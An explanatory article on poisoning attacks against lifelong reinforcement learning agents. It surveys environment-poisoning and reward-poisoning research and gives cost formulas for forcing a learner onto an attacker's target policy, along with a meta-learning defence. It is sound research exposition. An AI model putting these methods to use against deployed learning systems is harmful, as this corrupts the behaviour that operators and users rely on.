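# Poisoning attacks on lifelong reinforcement learning agents

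## What lifelong reinforcement learning is and why its training and testing overlap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward later. Most agents learn a single task, after which their designers switch the learning off. A lifelong reinforcement learning agent instead meets one task after another and keeps learning, building on what earlier tasks taught it. (Many researchers say "continual" where others say "lifelong"; both names cover the same field.)

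A poisoning attack corrupts the experience from which an agent learns, so that it learns the behaviour an attacker wants or learns badly. Poisoning a lifelong agent could change both how it acts now and what it carries into later tasks that the attacker never tampers with. Security researchers have studied the poisoning of single-task agents since about 2017, but they have mostly mentioned the lifelong case as future work.

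### The learning loop

Picture a robot that carries parcels around an office building. At each step the robot is in some state: its position, its load, which doors stand open. It chooses an action, such as turning left or calling a lift, and the building returns a new state and a reward, say 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a late one. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write as $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma \rangle$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions; $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; $r(s,a)$ is the reward; and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule by which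 it chooses, a probability for each action in each state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Many algorithms learn how to act by estimating action values. The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps an estimate of each value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward a target computed from the reward and the next state. A number called the step size sets how far the estimate moves.

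The robot can only learn about actions it tries. Suppose the building has two lifts, and that parcels sent by the north lift arrive on time 80 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the south lift. The robot doesn't know this. It has to spend some trips finding out (exploration) and would like to spend the rest on the lift that now looks better (exploitation). Reduced to this one repeated choice the problem is a bandit, the simplest in reinforcement learning, and its lifts are the bandit's arms. The standard measure of how well an agent manages the balance is regret, the true reward it loses by not having taken the best action from the start:

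$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the better lift and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the lift the robot took on trip $t$. If it takes the south lift on 50 of its first 200 trips, its regret is 50 × 0.2 = 10. Ten parcels, on average, came late that need not have.

Now the owner moves the robot to a second building, and then a third. Each building has its own layout and reward rule, so each is a separate task, and the robot's lifetime is the sequence of these tasks. The robot must explore again after every move, but it may have learned that lifts near a loading bay tend to be slow, and so need fewer trial trips in the fifth building than in the first. How much it explores depends on where it is in its lifetime and on what it learned in earlier buildings.

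### Poisoning, deception and the date between them

Suppose an attacker can edit the log the robot learns from, and marks some of the north lift's on-time deliveries as late. Once more than a quarter of its on-time deliveries are marked late, the north lift's average falls below 0.6 and the robot learns to prefer the south lift. The policy then stays wrong for as long as nobody retrains the robot, even if the attacker makes no further edits. This is a poisoning attack, and the behaviour the attacker wants (always take the south lift) is the target policy.

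A test-time attack deceives the agent while it is operating, without changing its policy. Suppose the robot has finished learning, prefers the faster north lift, and tells the lifts apart by a barcode on each door. If somebody swaps the barcodes, the robot will board the slow lift until somebody swaps them back, and then it will perform as well as before.

Xu's doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), divides attacks into test-time attacks and poisoning attacks. Xu credits Huang and colleagues with the first attack on deep reinforcement learning, in 2017. They altered the image the agent saw at every time step, and its performance dropped sharply. Other researchers then altered fewer steps by choosing those where an alteration would do the most damage. Xu groups poisoning attacks by whether they corrupt the states the agent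 perceives, its actions, its rewards, or the environment in which it trains.

Attacks can be divided into training-time and test-time only if learning stops at some point. A corrupted input can alter the policy before that point, but only single actions afterwards. If the robot never stops learning, the same barcode trick that works at test time also changes its policy. After enough late parcels, the robot learns that the lift with the "south" barcode is now quicker and switches to it. This is a correct adaptation to the building as the robot observes it, but when the barcodes are returned to their proper doors, the robot boards the slow lift without any further interference from the attacker.

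Xu notes on page 27 of the thesis that reinforcement learning does not always have a clear division between training and testing, and that the division is least clear in lifelong reinforcement learning, where an agent faces a series of tasks and should learn each one faster by drawing on the ones before. Xu writes that such an agent alternates between training and testing, and that how much it should explore rather than exploit changes over its lifetime. Xu mentions these two complications in a single paragraph and does not work out either. Xu calls the poisoning of lifelong agents an interesting research topic but studies only single-task agents, and suggests that attacks on those could serve as a basis for the lifelong case.

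If training and testing alternate, an attacker has many chances to corrupt what the agent learns instead of one, but the agent also has many chances to unlearn it. If exploration rises and falls, the same corrupted reward can strongly affect a robot that is new to a building and hardly affect one that has settled in. The reverse can also happen, because a settled robot may never again try the lift that an attacker has taught it to avoid.

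### Learning that does not stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a lifelong reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. If a robot could learn about every kind of building in ten years and then safely stop learning, its problem would not meet this definition.

Formally, an agent is a function from a history (all actions and observations so far) to probabilities for the next action. The analyst chooses a set of simple agents, called the basis. For the robot, this might be every fixed policy that its neural network can represent, one for each setting of the network's weights. A learning rule determines which member of the basis the agent follows after each history. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as switching among the members of some basis, and that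 infinitely many bases work for each agent. An agent "reaches" the basis if, after at least one possible history, it behaves forever like one fixed member. $\Lambda^*$ is the set of agents that perform best in the given environment. The problem is one of lifelong reinforcement learning when no agent in $\Lambda^*$ reaches the basis. It follows that no fixed policy in the basis is optimal, even if it performs well for a while.

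Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has ten possible tasks. At each step, the task changes with probability 0.001, and the agent sees its position but not which task is running. They compare two Q-learning agents that each act at random 15 per cent of the time. One keeps a constant step size of 0.1, while the other shrinks its step size to zero, as textbooks recommend for an unchanging environment. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size keeps learning and collects more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

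An agent whose step size has shrunk to zero is hard to poison because new experience no longer changes its estimates, but it also performs poorly in a changing world. Designers who make an agent safer by stopping its learning on a fixed date therefore sacrifice performance. Continued learning does not automatically repair the damage from poisoning either. With the same settings as before, if an attacker makes the delivery robot wrongly rate the south lift as better, the robot will take the north lift only when a random choice falls there, which with two lifts is 7.5 per cent of trips. Its estimate of the north lift can recover only on those trips.

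The definition depends on the choice of basis, so the same agent may never settle relative to one basis but be settled relative to another. Abel and colleagues concede this, but answer that in practice the hardware and the network's architecture usually determine the basis. The dependence helps show how an agent can be attacked. For example, a network with fixed weights may still read a record of its recent actions and rewards before it acts. Relative to the basis of weight settings, it has stopped learning, and an engineer would say that training is over. Relative to the basis of policies that ignore the record, it is still switching between policies, and someone who can falsify the record can steer the switches. Whether learning has stopped therefore depends on which part of the agent is meant. Abel and colleagues also prove that, even with the basis specified, no general procedure can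 decide from a description of an agent and its environment whether the agent will ever settle.

Change in the world keeps these agents from settling, and Khetarpal and colleagues classify that change by its scope and its driver. Scope means which parts of the problem vary: the rewards, the transition probabilities, the available actions, the states or the way the agent observes them. The driver is what the variation depends on. Passive change happens whatever the agent does, as when the owner moves the robot. Active change depends on the agent's own actions, as when office staff start avoiding the corridors that the robot uses most. Hybrid change mixes the two, and in the stationary case expected behaviour doesn't shift. Change may also be gradual, with a limit on how fast anything can move, or piecewise, with constant periods between sudden switches. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable,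 because an environment that changes arbitrarily gives a learner no consistent signal to learn from.

These categories also cover attacks. An attacker who falsifies the delivery log every Monday causes a passive change in the rewards, while one who watches which lift the robot takes and falsifies the log accordingly causes an active change. The categories describe how the world varies, whether or not anyone intends harm, so a learner that adapts to change in general will also adapt to an attack.

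The survey's own example of a lifelong learner is a taxi agent that meets morning rush hour, lunchtime and evening rush hour in turn. If it tunes its policy only to the traffic of the moment, it takes many learning steps in one mode with no regard for the others and forgets them, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Khetarpal and colleagues trace this to the objective. Most methods for learning in separate episodes maximise reward up to the end of the current episode, step $H$; a lifelong agent ought to maximise

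$$J(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} R_{t+H-1}\right]}_{\text{this episode}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^{H} R_{t+H} + \dots\right]}_{\text{the rest of the lifetime}}$$

and the difference between the two objectives is precisely the reward from step $H$ onwards. Evaluations of attacks can make the same omission. Somebody who measures the damage of a poisoning attack only up to the end of the task in which it happened has left out the term in which a lifelong agent would go on paying for it.

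### Where the split between training and testing fails

Test protocols for lifelong agents show most clearly the alternation that Xu describes. In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines, which produced five systems for settings including simulated driving, drone flight, household robotics and the strategy game StarCraft 2. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme assessed them. A lifetime begins when the agent is ready to deploy, and consists of alternating learning and evaluation blocks. In a learning block the agent gains experience of one task and updates its weights. In an evaluation block the testers freeze the agent and measure how well it does on the tasks. *L2Explorer* (2022), an open-world test environment,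 follows the same pattern of pretraining, deployment on a sequence of tasks, and periodic freezing.

The distinction between training-time and test-time attacks holds within an evaluation block, where the agent's weights are frozen and an attacker who deceives it changes only its actions. It doesn't hold across blocks, because poison from a learning block affects the evaluations that follow, and learning then resumes from the same weights.

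The same measurements could apply to attacks almost unchanged. Backward transfer is the agent's performance on an old task after it learns a new one, divided by its performance on the old task before. If the robot delivers 90 per cent of parcels on time in building A, trains in building B, and then delivers 72 per cent on time in A, backward transfer from B to A is 0.8. Any value below 1 means interference. Forward transfer is the same kind of ratio for a task that the agent has not yet trained on. An attacker who can reach only building B, and wants to worsen the robot's performance in A or C, is trying to lower these ratios. To show that an attack succeeded, an experimenter would have to run the same lifetime without the attack, because ordinary forgetting also pushes backward transfer below 1.

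Baker and colleagues used two kinds of schedule. A condensed scenario gives each task one long learning block, and a dispersed one splits the same amount of experience into three shorter blocks with other tasks in between. No one seems to have compared the two under attack. A condensed schedule would probably give the attacker only one opportunity to attack each task and the victim no later chance to correct the damage there, while a dispersed schedule would give the attacker more opportunities and the victim more chances to recover. The victim might still not recover, though. The programme's evaluators tried to devise a measure of how quickly an agent's performance recovers after a drop, assuming that it would recover when the task returned. They gave up partly because some systems never recovered sufficiently, even after nothing worse than a change of task.

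Evaluation blocks are also a laboratory convenience. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, contrast the usual agent, which learns in a static environment and is tested on one task for a finite time, with real-world agents, which may have to operate indefinitely as the task changes. A delivery robot in an office building does not stop work to be tested. It learns from the deliveries it makes, so an attacker who spoils a delivery also spoils what the robot learns from it. Khetarpal and colleagues treat learning during use as one of the features that distinguish lifelong reinforcement learning from related approaches such as transfer learning, which usually has separate pre-training and fine-tuning phases. Builders of lifelong agents have had to adjust their scoring to account for learning during use. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022),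 which concerns an agent for real-time strategy games, reports metrics for the agent's behaviour during learning blocks as well as its results when frozen.

The division between training and testing also breaks down between tasks, even if each task has separate training and test phases. Whatever the robot learned in building A (its weights, value estimates, exploration habits and stored records of old trips) is the starting point for learning in building B. Any fault in what it learned may therefore distort its training in B, even though training in A is over. The usual test at the end of a task may not find the fault, because the robot can do well in A despite having learned something about lifts that is harmless there but ruinous in B.

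A recent definition gives this carry-over something like a measure. Rojas and Lee adopt it from a later paper by Abel and colleagues, and it treats an agent's plasticity as the degree to which its observations in one interval of time, from $a$ to $b$, can influence its actions in another, from $c$ to $d$:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \, \mathbb{I}(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

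The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for the information that flows from the observations to the actions, and the maximum is taken over a set of environments. The formula is meant to describe an agent's capacity to adapt, and Rojas and Lee require that new observations never stop influencing a risk-aware lifelong agent. Corrupted observations can influence the agent in the same way as uncorrupted ones. If the first interval is the robot's stay in building A and the second is its stay in building B, the formula concerns the influence that an attacker in A would need to do harm in B. Nobody has yet used it to study such an attack, and estimating it for a real agent would be hard.

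### Describing an attacker

Comparing attacks requires a common way to describe attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Vassilev's presentation of the scheme gives examples of attacker capabilities, such as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries. Xu's list of states, actions, rewards and environment is more useful for reinforcement learning. An outsider can reach some of these more easily than others. Xu points out that a robot may compute its rewards internally from its own sensors, where no attacker can reach them, and therefore studies attacks that alter physical properties of the training environment. The size or number of the changes is called the attack's cost, and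 a limit on it is called the attacker's budget.

Attacks on single-task agents can be timed in two ways. In an offline attack, the attacker alters a finished data set once, before the agent learns from it. In an online attack, the attacker intervenes step by step as the agent learns and can respond to what it does. A lifelong agent keeps learning while it is in use, so "during training" is too vague to describe when an attack happens. The description has to give the point in the agent's lifetime, such as the first week in a new building or the last quiet month before a move.

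White-box attackers know the victim's learning algorithm and its parameters, black-box attackers know neither, and grey-box attackers fall in between. In lifelong learning, attackers can also differ in what they know about upcoming tasks. According to Baker and colleagues, the distinguishing feature of lifelong learning is that the system doesn't know the number, order or duration of its tasks in advance. An attacker may not know these either. But a building manager who decides where the robot goes next would know more about its future than the robot does, and could plant an error in the building where it will matter later.

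The attacker may want the agent to perform badly in any way (an untargeted attack) or to follow a particular policy (a targeted attack). Vassilev's list of goals also includes extracting private data and bypassing a system's usage restrictions, which have little to do with poisoning a robot's policy.

When an agent learns only one task, poisoning corrupts and harms that same task. In lifelong learning, an attacker who corrupts one task can cause harm in an earlier or later one. Corrupted training in building B may make the robot forget what it knew about building A, or leave it unable to learn its way around building C. The harm may also stay hidden until the robot enters a building with some particular feature. Which of these an attacker can bring about matters in practice, because the owner of building A may guard its logs carefully but have no say in what happens in B.

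### What researchers have attacked so far

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack on a reinforcement learning agent that keeps updating its weights over a sequence of tasks. Xu left this problem open. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a theoretical study of how to force a target policy on a single-task agent, had already listed agents that transfer knowledge between tasks as an interesting topic for future work.

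Poisoning has been studied in closely related settings. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with agents that face many tasks and adapt to each by reading a record of recent experience, without changing their weights. Research on continual learning, the supervised counterpart in which a model (usually an image classifier) trains on one task after another, has gone further in studying attacks on task sequences. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) shows that corrupting a single task's data can harm performance on past and future tasks, and *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) examines attacks on one round of training that hinder later rounds. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* models the whole sequence as a game between attacker and defender.

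Existing experiments attack either reinforcement learning or sequential training, but not both in the same system. The combination has at least one property that neither part has alone: a poisoned policy can change the data the agent collects in later tasks, long after the attack has ended. A robot with a poisoned policy, for example, goes to different places and so gathers different experience, both in its current building and in the next. In the sequential training experiments, a classifier's mistakes do not affect which images it receives next.

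## An attack through the physics of the training environment

In the single-task attacks that Xu offers as a basis for the lifelong case, the attacker alters the physical conditions in which the agent trains, such as the slope of a hill, the friction of a floor or the strength of the wind, without tampering with the agent's rewards or memory. The agent can't observe these quantities directly, but they determine the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and so affect the results of its actions. For example, if somebody waxes the floor outside the north lift and a delivery robot keeps sliding past the door, the south lift becomes the quicker one. The robot logs this accurately and correctly learns to use the south lift, but that lesson is wrong once the wax wears off.

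Zinovi Rabinovich, who supervised the thesis, worked on a benign version of the idea, called "behaviour cultivation", in 2010. A teacher steers a learner towards a chosen behaviour with the smallest possible changes to the learner's surroundings, even if that behaviour would not otherwise earn the most reward. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned the teacher into an attacker and made the changes respond to the learner's progress. They point out that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent.

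### A learner that trains on another learner

The attack consists of two learning processes that run at different speeds. The victim learns its task as usual in the current terrain. The attacker is a second reinforcement learning agent whose environment includes the victim. The attacker's state is the victim's current policy plus the alterations so far, its action is the next alteration, and the resulting transition is whatever the victim learns in the altered terrain. In each round, the attacker observes the victim's policy, changes the terrain, and lets the victim train for a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't have to follow every step the victim takes.

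After each round the attacker pays a cost. Let $p_0$ be the natural transition probabilities and $p_i$ those in force in round $i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the victim's policy and $\pi^*$ the target policy. Xu and colleagues combine physics and behaviour in one quantity, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and that the victim then chooses action $a'$:

$$P_i(s',a'|s,a) = p_i(s'|s,a)\,\pi_i(a'|s'), \qquad P^*(s',a'|s,a) = p_0(s'|s,a)\,\pi^*(a'|s')$$

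$P^*$ describes the attacker's ideal, a victim that follows the target policy in an unaltered world. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate between the two, a measure of how far one random process departs from another:

$$c_i = \sum_{s,a} q_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s) \sum_{s',a'} P_i(s',a'|s,a)\,\log\frac{P_i(s',a'|s,a)}{P^*(s',a'|s,a)}$$

where $q_i(s)$ is the share of its time that the victim spends in state $s$ in the long run. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost separates into two parts: how much the terrain has changed, and how far the victim still is from the target policy. Both parts count only where the victim goes, so an alteration in a corner it never visits is free. The attacker can also specify actions for a few target states and accept whatever the victim does elsewhere.

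The attacker learns to keep this cost low by practicing on a stand-in victim (a "proxy"). It attacks the proxy until the proxy takes the desired action in every target state, then resets both the proxy and the terrain and starts again. In the 2021 version, the attacker must know exactly how the terrain works, including how each alteration changes the transition probabilities.

### Grid worlds

The first test used a small grid of cells at different heights to represent rough ground. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and its chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on the difference in height. The attacker raises and lowers cells so that the agent will learn a different route from the one that is best on the original terrain. In the altered terrain, the target route runs downhill from start to goal, and the other routes have become rugged. By the end of training,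 the victim took the desired action in 95 per cent of the target states. An attack that falsified the victim's rewards reached 40 per cent, or 85 per cent when it could also freeze the victim's value estimates in states where the attack had already succeeded. Xu's thesis reports nearly 100 per cent for the terrain attack in its version of the comparison.

In a second grid, the reward is 1 for a nearer goal and 2 for a farther one, but each step carries a penalty of 1, so the nearer goal is the better choice. The attack steered the victim towards the farther goal with 94 per cent success. It made at least one large change to the environment, raising the probability of staying put by 0.793 for one action in one cell.

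Xu and colleagues argue that an attack strategy developed on one learner should work on others, because the environment determines which policy is best and the learning algorithm only determines how quickly the agent finds it. They tested this with Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative that learns from the action the agent actually takes next) and Monte Carlo learning, which updates only at the end of each episode. A strategy developed on any of the three exceeded 80 per cent success on all of them within 3,000 steps. Q-learning was the best proxy, which they attribute partly to its exploring more. The argument holds only if the victim explores enough to find the best policy in the altered environment, and a lifelong agent that has already settled on a policy might not.

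In a harder version, the attacker can't read the victim's policy and has to infer it from the victim's recent movements. This attack took longer but was about as successful. Xu later extended the method to groups. A strategy developed on three proxy agents poisoned fifteen agents within three rounds, with each agent training in its own copy of the environment. The group version also gives the attacker an incentive to keep the victims behaving alike, since a single agent behaving oddly might reveal the attack.

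### An unknown agent in an unknown environment

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, dropped the requirement that the attacker understand the environment. Their attacker can change certain physical settings and watch the victim move, but it knows neither the victim's algorithm nor what the settings do. A neural network, the encoder, compresses each observed trajectory into a short list of numbers, $z_i$. Two more networks must predict the victim's actions and the environment's responses from $z_i$, so training pushes the encoder to keep information about both. The attacker also encodes examples of the behaviour it wants, as $z^*$. The cost of a round becomes

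$$c_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{z_i \cdot z^*}{\|z_i\|\,\|z^*\|}\right) + \omega\,\frac{\|e_i - e_0\|}{\|e_{\text{limit}} - e_0\|}$$

where $e_i$ stands for the current physical settings, $e_0$ for the natural ones and $e_{\text{limit}}$ for the most extreme ones allowed. The first term shrinks as the victim's trajectories come to resemble the target. The second grows with every alteration, including those in places the victim never visits, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them.

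In a grid world, this attack did about as well as the fully informed one. Raising $\omega$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the total alteration at the point of complete success by about a quarter, from 21.55 to 16.11 (as a Euclidean distance). Two thirds of that reduction came from raising $\omega$ from 0 to 0.1. Strategies that make smaller alterations are also harder to learn. Rehearsal converged within 300 episodes at $\omega = 0.1$ but took 800 at $\omega = 0.5$.

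The more demanding test used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that should land gently between two flags. The attacker controlled only the wind, which it could change every 80 training episodes, and wanted the craft to hover around the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. The victims were DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and two methods that adjust the policy directly, PPO and the simpler VPG. An attack counted as successful once the victim's trajectories were more than 90 per cent similar to the target. This took two rounds for DQN, three for PPO and ten for VPG, whether the attacker had practised on DQN or on PPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each victim updates its policy, which would mean that agents that adapt faster can also be poisoned faster.

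The similarity score is weak evidence because it comes from the attacker's own encoder. But the poisoned DQN and PPO agents also followed the target trajectories in natural conditions, so the damage persisted without the altered wind, at least while the policy stayed fixed.

It is less clear whether the target policy would survive further learning. Xu reports that the DQN victim's similarity to the target fell towards the end of the first round, while it was still training in the wind the attacker had chosen, and takes this as a sign that the attacker has to keep intervening. Neither the papers nor the thesis reports what happens if the victim goes on learning after the natural wind returns. The target policy would then no longer be the best one, so a victim that still explores ought to unlearn it. An experiment on a lifelong agent would have to measure how long this takes and whether the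 next task starts before it is complete.

### Repairing a poisoned policy

Xu's thesis also proposes a way to recover from a successful attack. An attacker who changes a slope or the length of a pole leaves the form of the physical laws intact, so systems that share those laws can pool what they learn about them. In the experiments, ten systems did this through a central server. The server holds a neural network, with weights $\theta$, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each system downloads $\theta$, adapts it to its own environment with a learning step on one batch of its data, measures the prediction error $L$ on a second batch, and reports that error without sending its raw experience. The server then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average error after adaptation:

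$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(D_k^{\text{second}},\; \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(D_k^{\text{first}}, \theta)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of systems, $D_k$ is the data of system $k$, and $\alpha$ is the learning step size. This approach, known as meta-learning, produces a starting point from which an agent can model a new environment with very little data. Before deployment, the poisoned agent downloads $\theta$, fits it to the natural environment with a few episodes of experience, and repairs its policy using trajectories generated by the fitted model.

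In a 5-by-5 grid, the agent's return recovered to its best level within about two episodes, using no more than 28 recorded steps, even when the attacker had poisoned 80 per cent of the systems. With all ten poisoned, the agent still recovered, but less well. An agent that had to build its model alone failed to recover. A simpler scheme, which averages what the systems learn without the meta-learning step, worked well with one poisoned system, less well with half of them poisoned, and not at all with all ten.

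The second test was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker changed the pole's length once, at the start of training, and the agents later faced poles of several lengths. Agents that had learned without a model of their own scored close to the maximum of 500 when they used the shared model. When they instead tried to repair their policies from an isolated local model, they did worse than with no repair.

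The 80 per cent figure comes from a favourable case, in which the poisoned systems had trained in altered terrain but accurately reported what they found there. Xu assumes that the sharing is secure, while acknowledging that a malicious participant could poison the common model. The method also needs a pause between training and deployment, which a lifelong agent that learns during deployment doesn't have. Xu notes that an attacker who alters the environment many times gives a meta-learning agent a range of conditions to learn from, whereas a single alteration teaches it nothing about how to adapt. A lifelong agent may have an advantage here, because its ordinary tasks might already supply that range.

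### From one task to a lifetime

Each attack strategy in this work is effective for only one task. In the grid world, for example, the victims must perform the same navigation task as the proxy. For future work, Xu proposes replacing the fixed target policy with a behaviour rule that would hold for any start and destination in the same terrain. For the delivery robot, "take the south lift from the lobby" might become "avoid the lift nearest the loading bay", which could also apply in another building. But the proposal covers several tasks in one environment, and a lifelong agent may encounter environments in which the attacker has never trained. Training is also slow, taking Xu and colleagues 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours) for the grid world, compared with 30 seconds to carry out the attack.

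Every victim had a single task, so we can only infer that these attacks would work on a lifelong agent. Attacking at intervals probably would, because it requires only that the victim is still learning, with no boundary between training and testing. Adapting to the victim by watching it move probably would too. The victims already carried some knowledge from one environment to another, since each alteration changed the transition probabilities and they responded with the policy they had learned under the old ones. Xu and colleagues remark that environment poisoning presumes an agent capable of transfer learning. However, the work dates from 2021 to 2023, and its LunarLander victims had only four possible actions, so the success rates are a poor guide to larger agents.

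The cost function would be harder to reuse because it measures every alteration against one natural environment, and a lifelong agent gets a new natural environment whenever its task changes. The experiments also assume that the victim is oblivious to the alterations and keeps learning normally. Xu and colleagues mention existing methods that detect shifts in physical settings and adjust to them, and a lifelong agent might well include one. An agent that detected a shift would still have to decide how to respond, because designers often vary training environments on purpose to make policies more general. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against blanket robustness to change and want a defence that can tell malicious changes from natural ones before it decides whether to resist or adapt.

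## Corrupted rewards, and what they cost an attacker while the victim explores

An attacker who can't change an agent's environment, such as the slope of a floor, may still be able to falsify the rewards it learns from. Theorists have calculated how much falsification such an attack needs, and the amount depends largely on how often the victim explores. A lifelong agent has to explore again whenever its task changes, so these calculations give a first estimate of how much falsification it would take to control one.

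### Paying only for trips in the wrong lift

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest victim, a bandit algorithm. The attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward that came back, and can subtract any amount from the reward before the learner receives it. The motivating examples are large recommendation and advertising systems, where separate components choose what to show, record the clicks and update the algorithm, so somebody could alter the record as it passes between them.

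The attacker wants the learner to choose an inferior target arm almost every time. Lowering the rewards of all the other arms achieves this while altering rewards by far less in total than inflating the target arm's rewards would. The attacker then alters a reward only when the learner tries one of the other arms, which happens less and less often as the attack succeeds. If it inflated the target arm's rewards instead, it would have to alter them in nearly every round once the attack worked, and the total alteration would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$.

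In the delivery robot example, 80 per cent of parcels arrive on time by the north lift and 60 per cent by the south lift, which is the target arm here. The attacker marks 37.5 per cent of the north lift's on-time deliveries as late, which lowers its apparent success rate to 50 per cent, and leaves the south lift's record alone. The attacker falsifies an average of 0.3 records per north lift trip, and in the poisoned log the south lift's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the north lift's.

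How many trips will the robot still make in the north lift? Suppose its algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $C \ln T$ over $T$ trips, where $C$ is some constant, as good bandit algorithms do. The guarantee applies to the rewards the robot receives, so each trip in the north lift now adds 0.1 to its regret. If $N$ is the expected number of those trips, then

$$0.1\,N \le C \ln T \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le 10\,C \ln T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{cost} = 0.3\,N \le 3\,C \ln T$$

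The same argument applies with more arms. The attacker lowers the average reward $\mu_i$ of each competing arm until it is at least $\epsilon$ below the target's average $\mu_K$. This takes a reduction of $\Delta_i = \max(\mu_i - \mu_K + \epsilon,\, 0)$ per trial, and the total cost is at most $\frac{C}{\epsilon} \ln T$ times the sum of these reductions.

The logarithm comes from the way a good learner explores. It keeps checking the arm that looks worse, because early bad luck may have misled it, but it does so less and less often. A common rule is to explore on trip $t$ with a probability proportional to $1/t$, and the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1T$ is roughly $\ln T + 0.58$. Making the task ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to that sum. An attacker therefore needs less total corruption against a victim that learns more efficiently.

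This calculation assumes the attacker knows the true average of every arm. Jun and colleagues' main contribution is an attack that doesn't need them. The attacker keeps its own running averages and, whenever the learner tries a non-target arm, subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that the cost grows logarithmically against two standard learners, $\epsilon$-greedy and UCB. $\epsilon$-greedy picks the arm with the highest average except for occasional random choices. UCB adds a bonus to the average of any arm it has rarely tried and picks the arm with the highest total.

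In a simulation with two arms, an $\epsilon$-greedy learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. A UCB learner chose it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without. The arms' average rewards never changed, and the attacker could subtract any amount from the rewards. Jun and colleagues note that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. A log that records only "late" or "on time" would produce such rewards.

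*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) lowers the cost of attacking UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ and gives the first proof that no attack can do much better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) covers algorithms designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily from round to round. An attacker can steer any such algorithm to a target arm at a cost that becomes negligible relative to $T$, provided the algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that its regret per round shrinks towards zero. The ability to handle changing rewards therefore doesn't protect an algorithm by itself, although researchers have built other algorithms specifically to withstand corruption.

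If the robot's exploration doesn't die away, the number of records the attacker must falsify grows in proportion to the number of trips rather than to its logarithm. Abel and colleagues' agents, for example, keep acting at random 15 per cent of the time. A robot that did the same would take the north lift on 7.5 per cent of its trips, and the attacker would have to falsify about 2,250 records in every 100,000 trips.

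### From a single choice to a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to agents that move between states. The attacker designs a fictitious environment in which the target policy earns at least $\epsilon$ more per step than any other policy, then feeds the learner rewards or transitions from that environment. Every deviation from the target policy adds to the learner's regret in the fictitious environment, so a learner with low regret there can't deviate very often. The number of deviations is at most proportional to the regret divided by $\epsilon$, plus a constant.

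Checking the target policy against every competitor would be hopeless. With ten states and four actions there are more than a million policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check those that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are thirty. For rewards, the smallest sufficient change that leaves the target actions alone is

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho_\dagger + \epsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right)$$

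where $\rho_\dagger$ is the average reward of the target policy, $\rho_{s,a}$ is that of the policy that differs from it only by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_{s,a}$ is the share of time this second policy spends in $s$. The division means that actions in rarely visited states need larger penalties. A deviation that seldom arises barely affects the average, so the attacker has to punish it heavily when it does.

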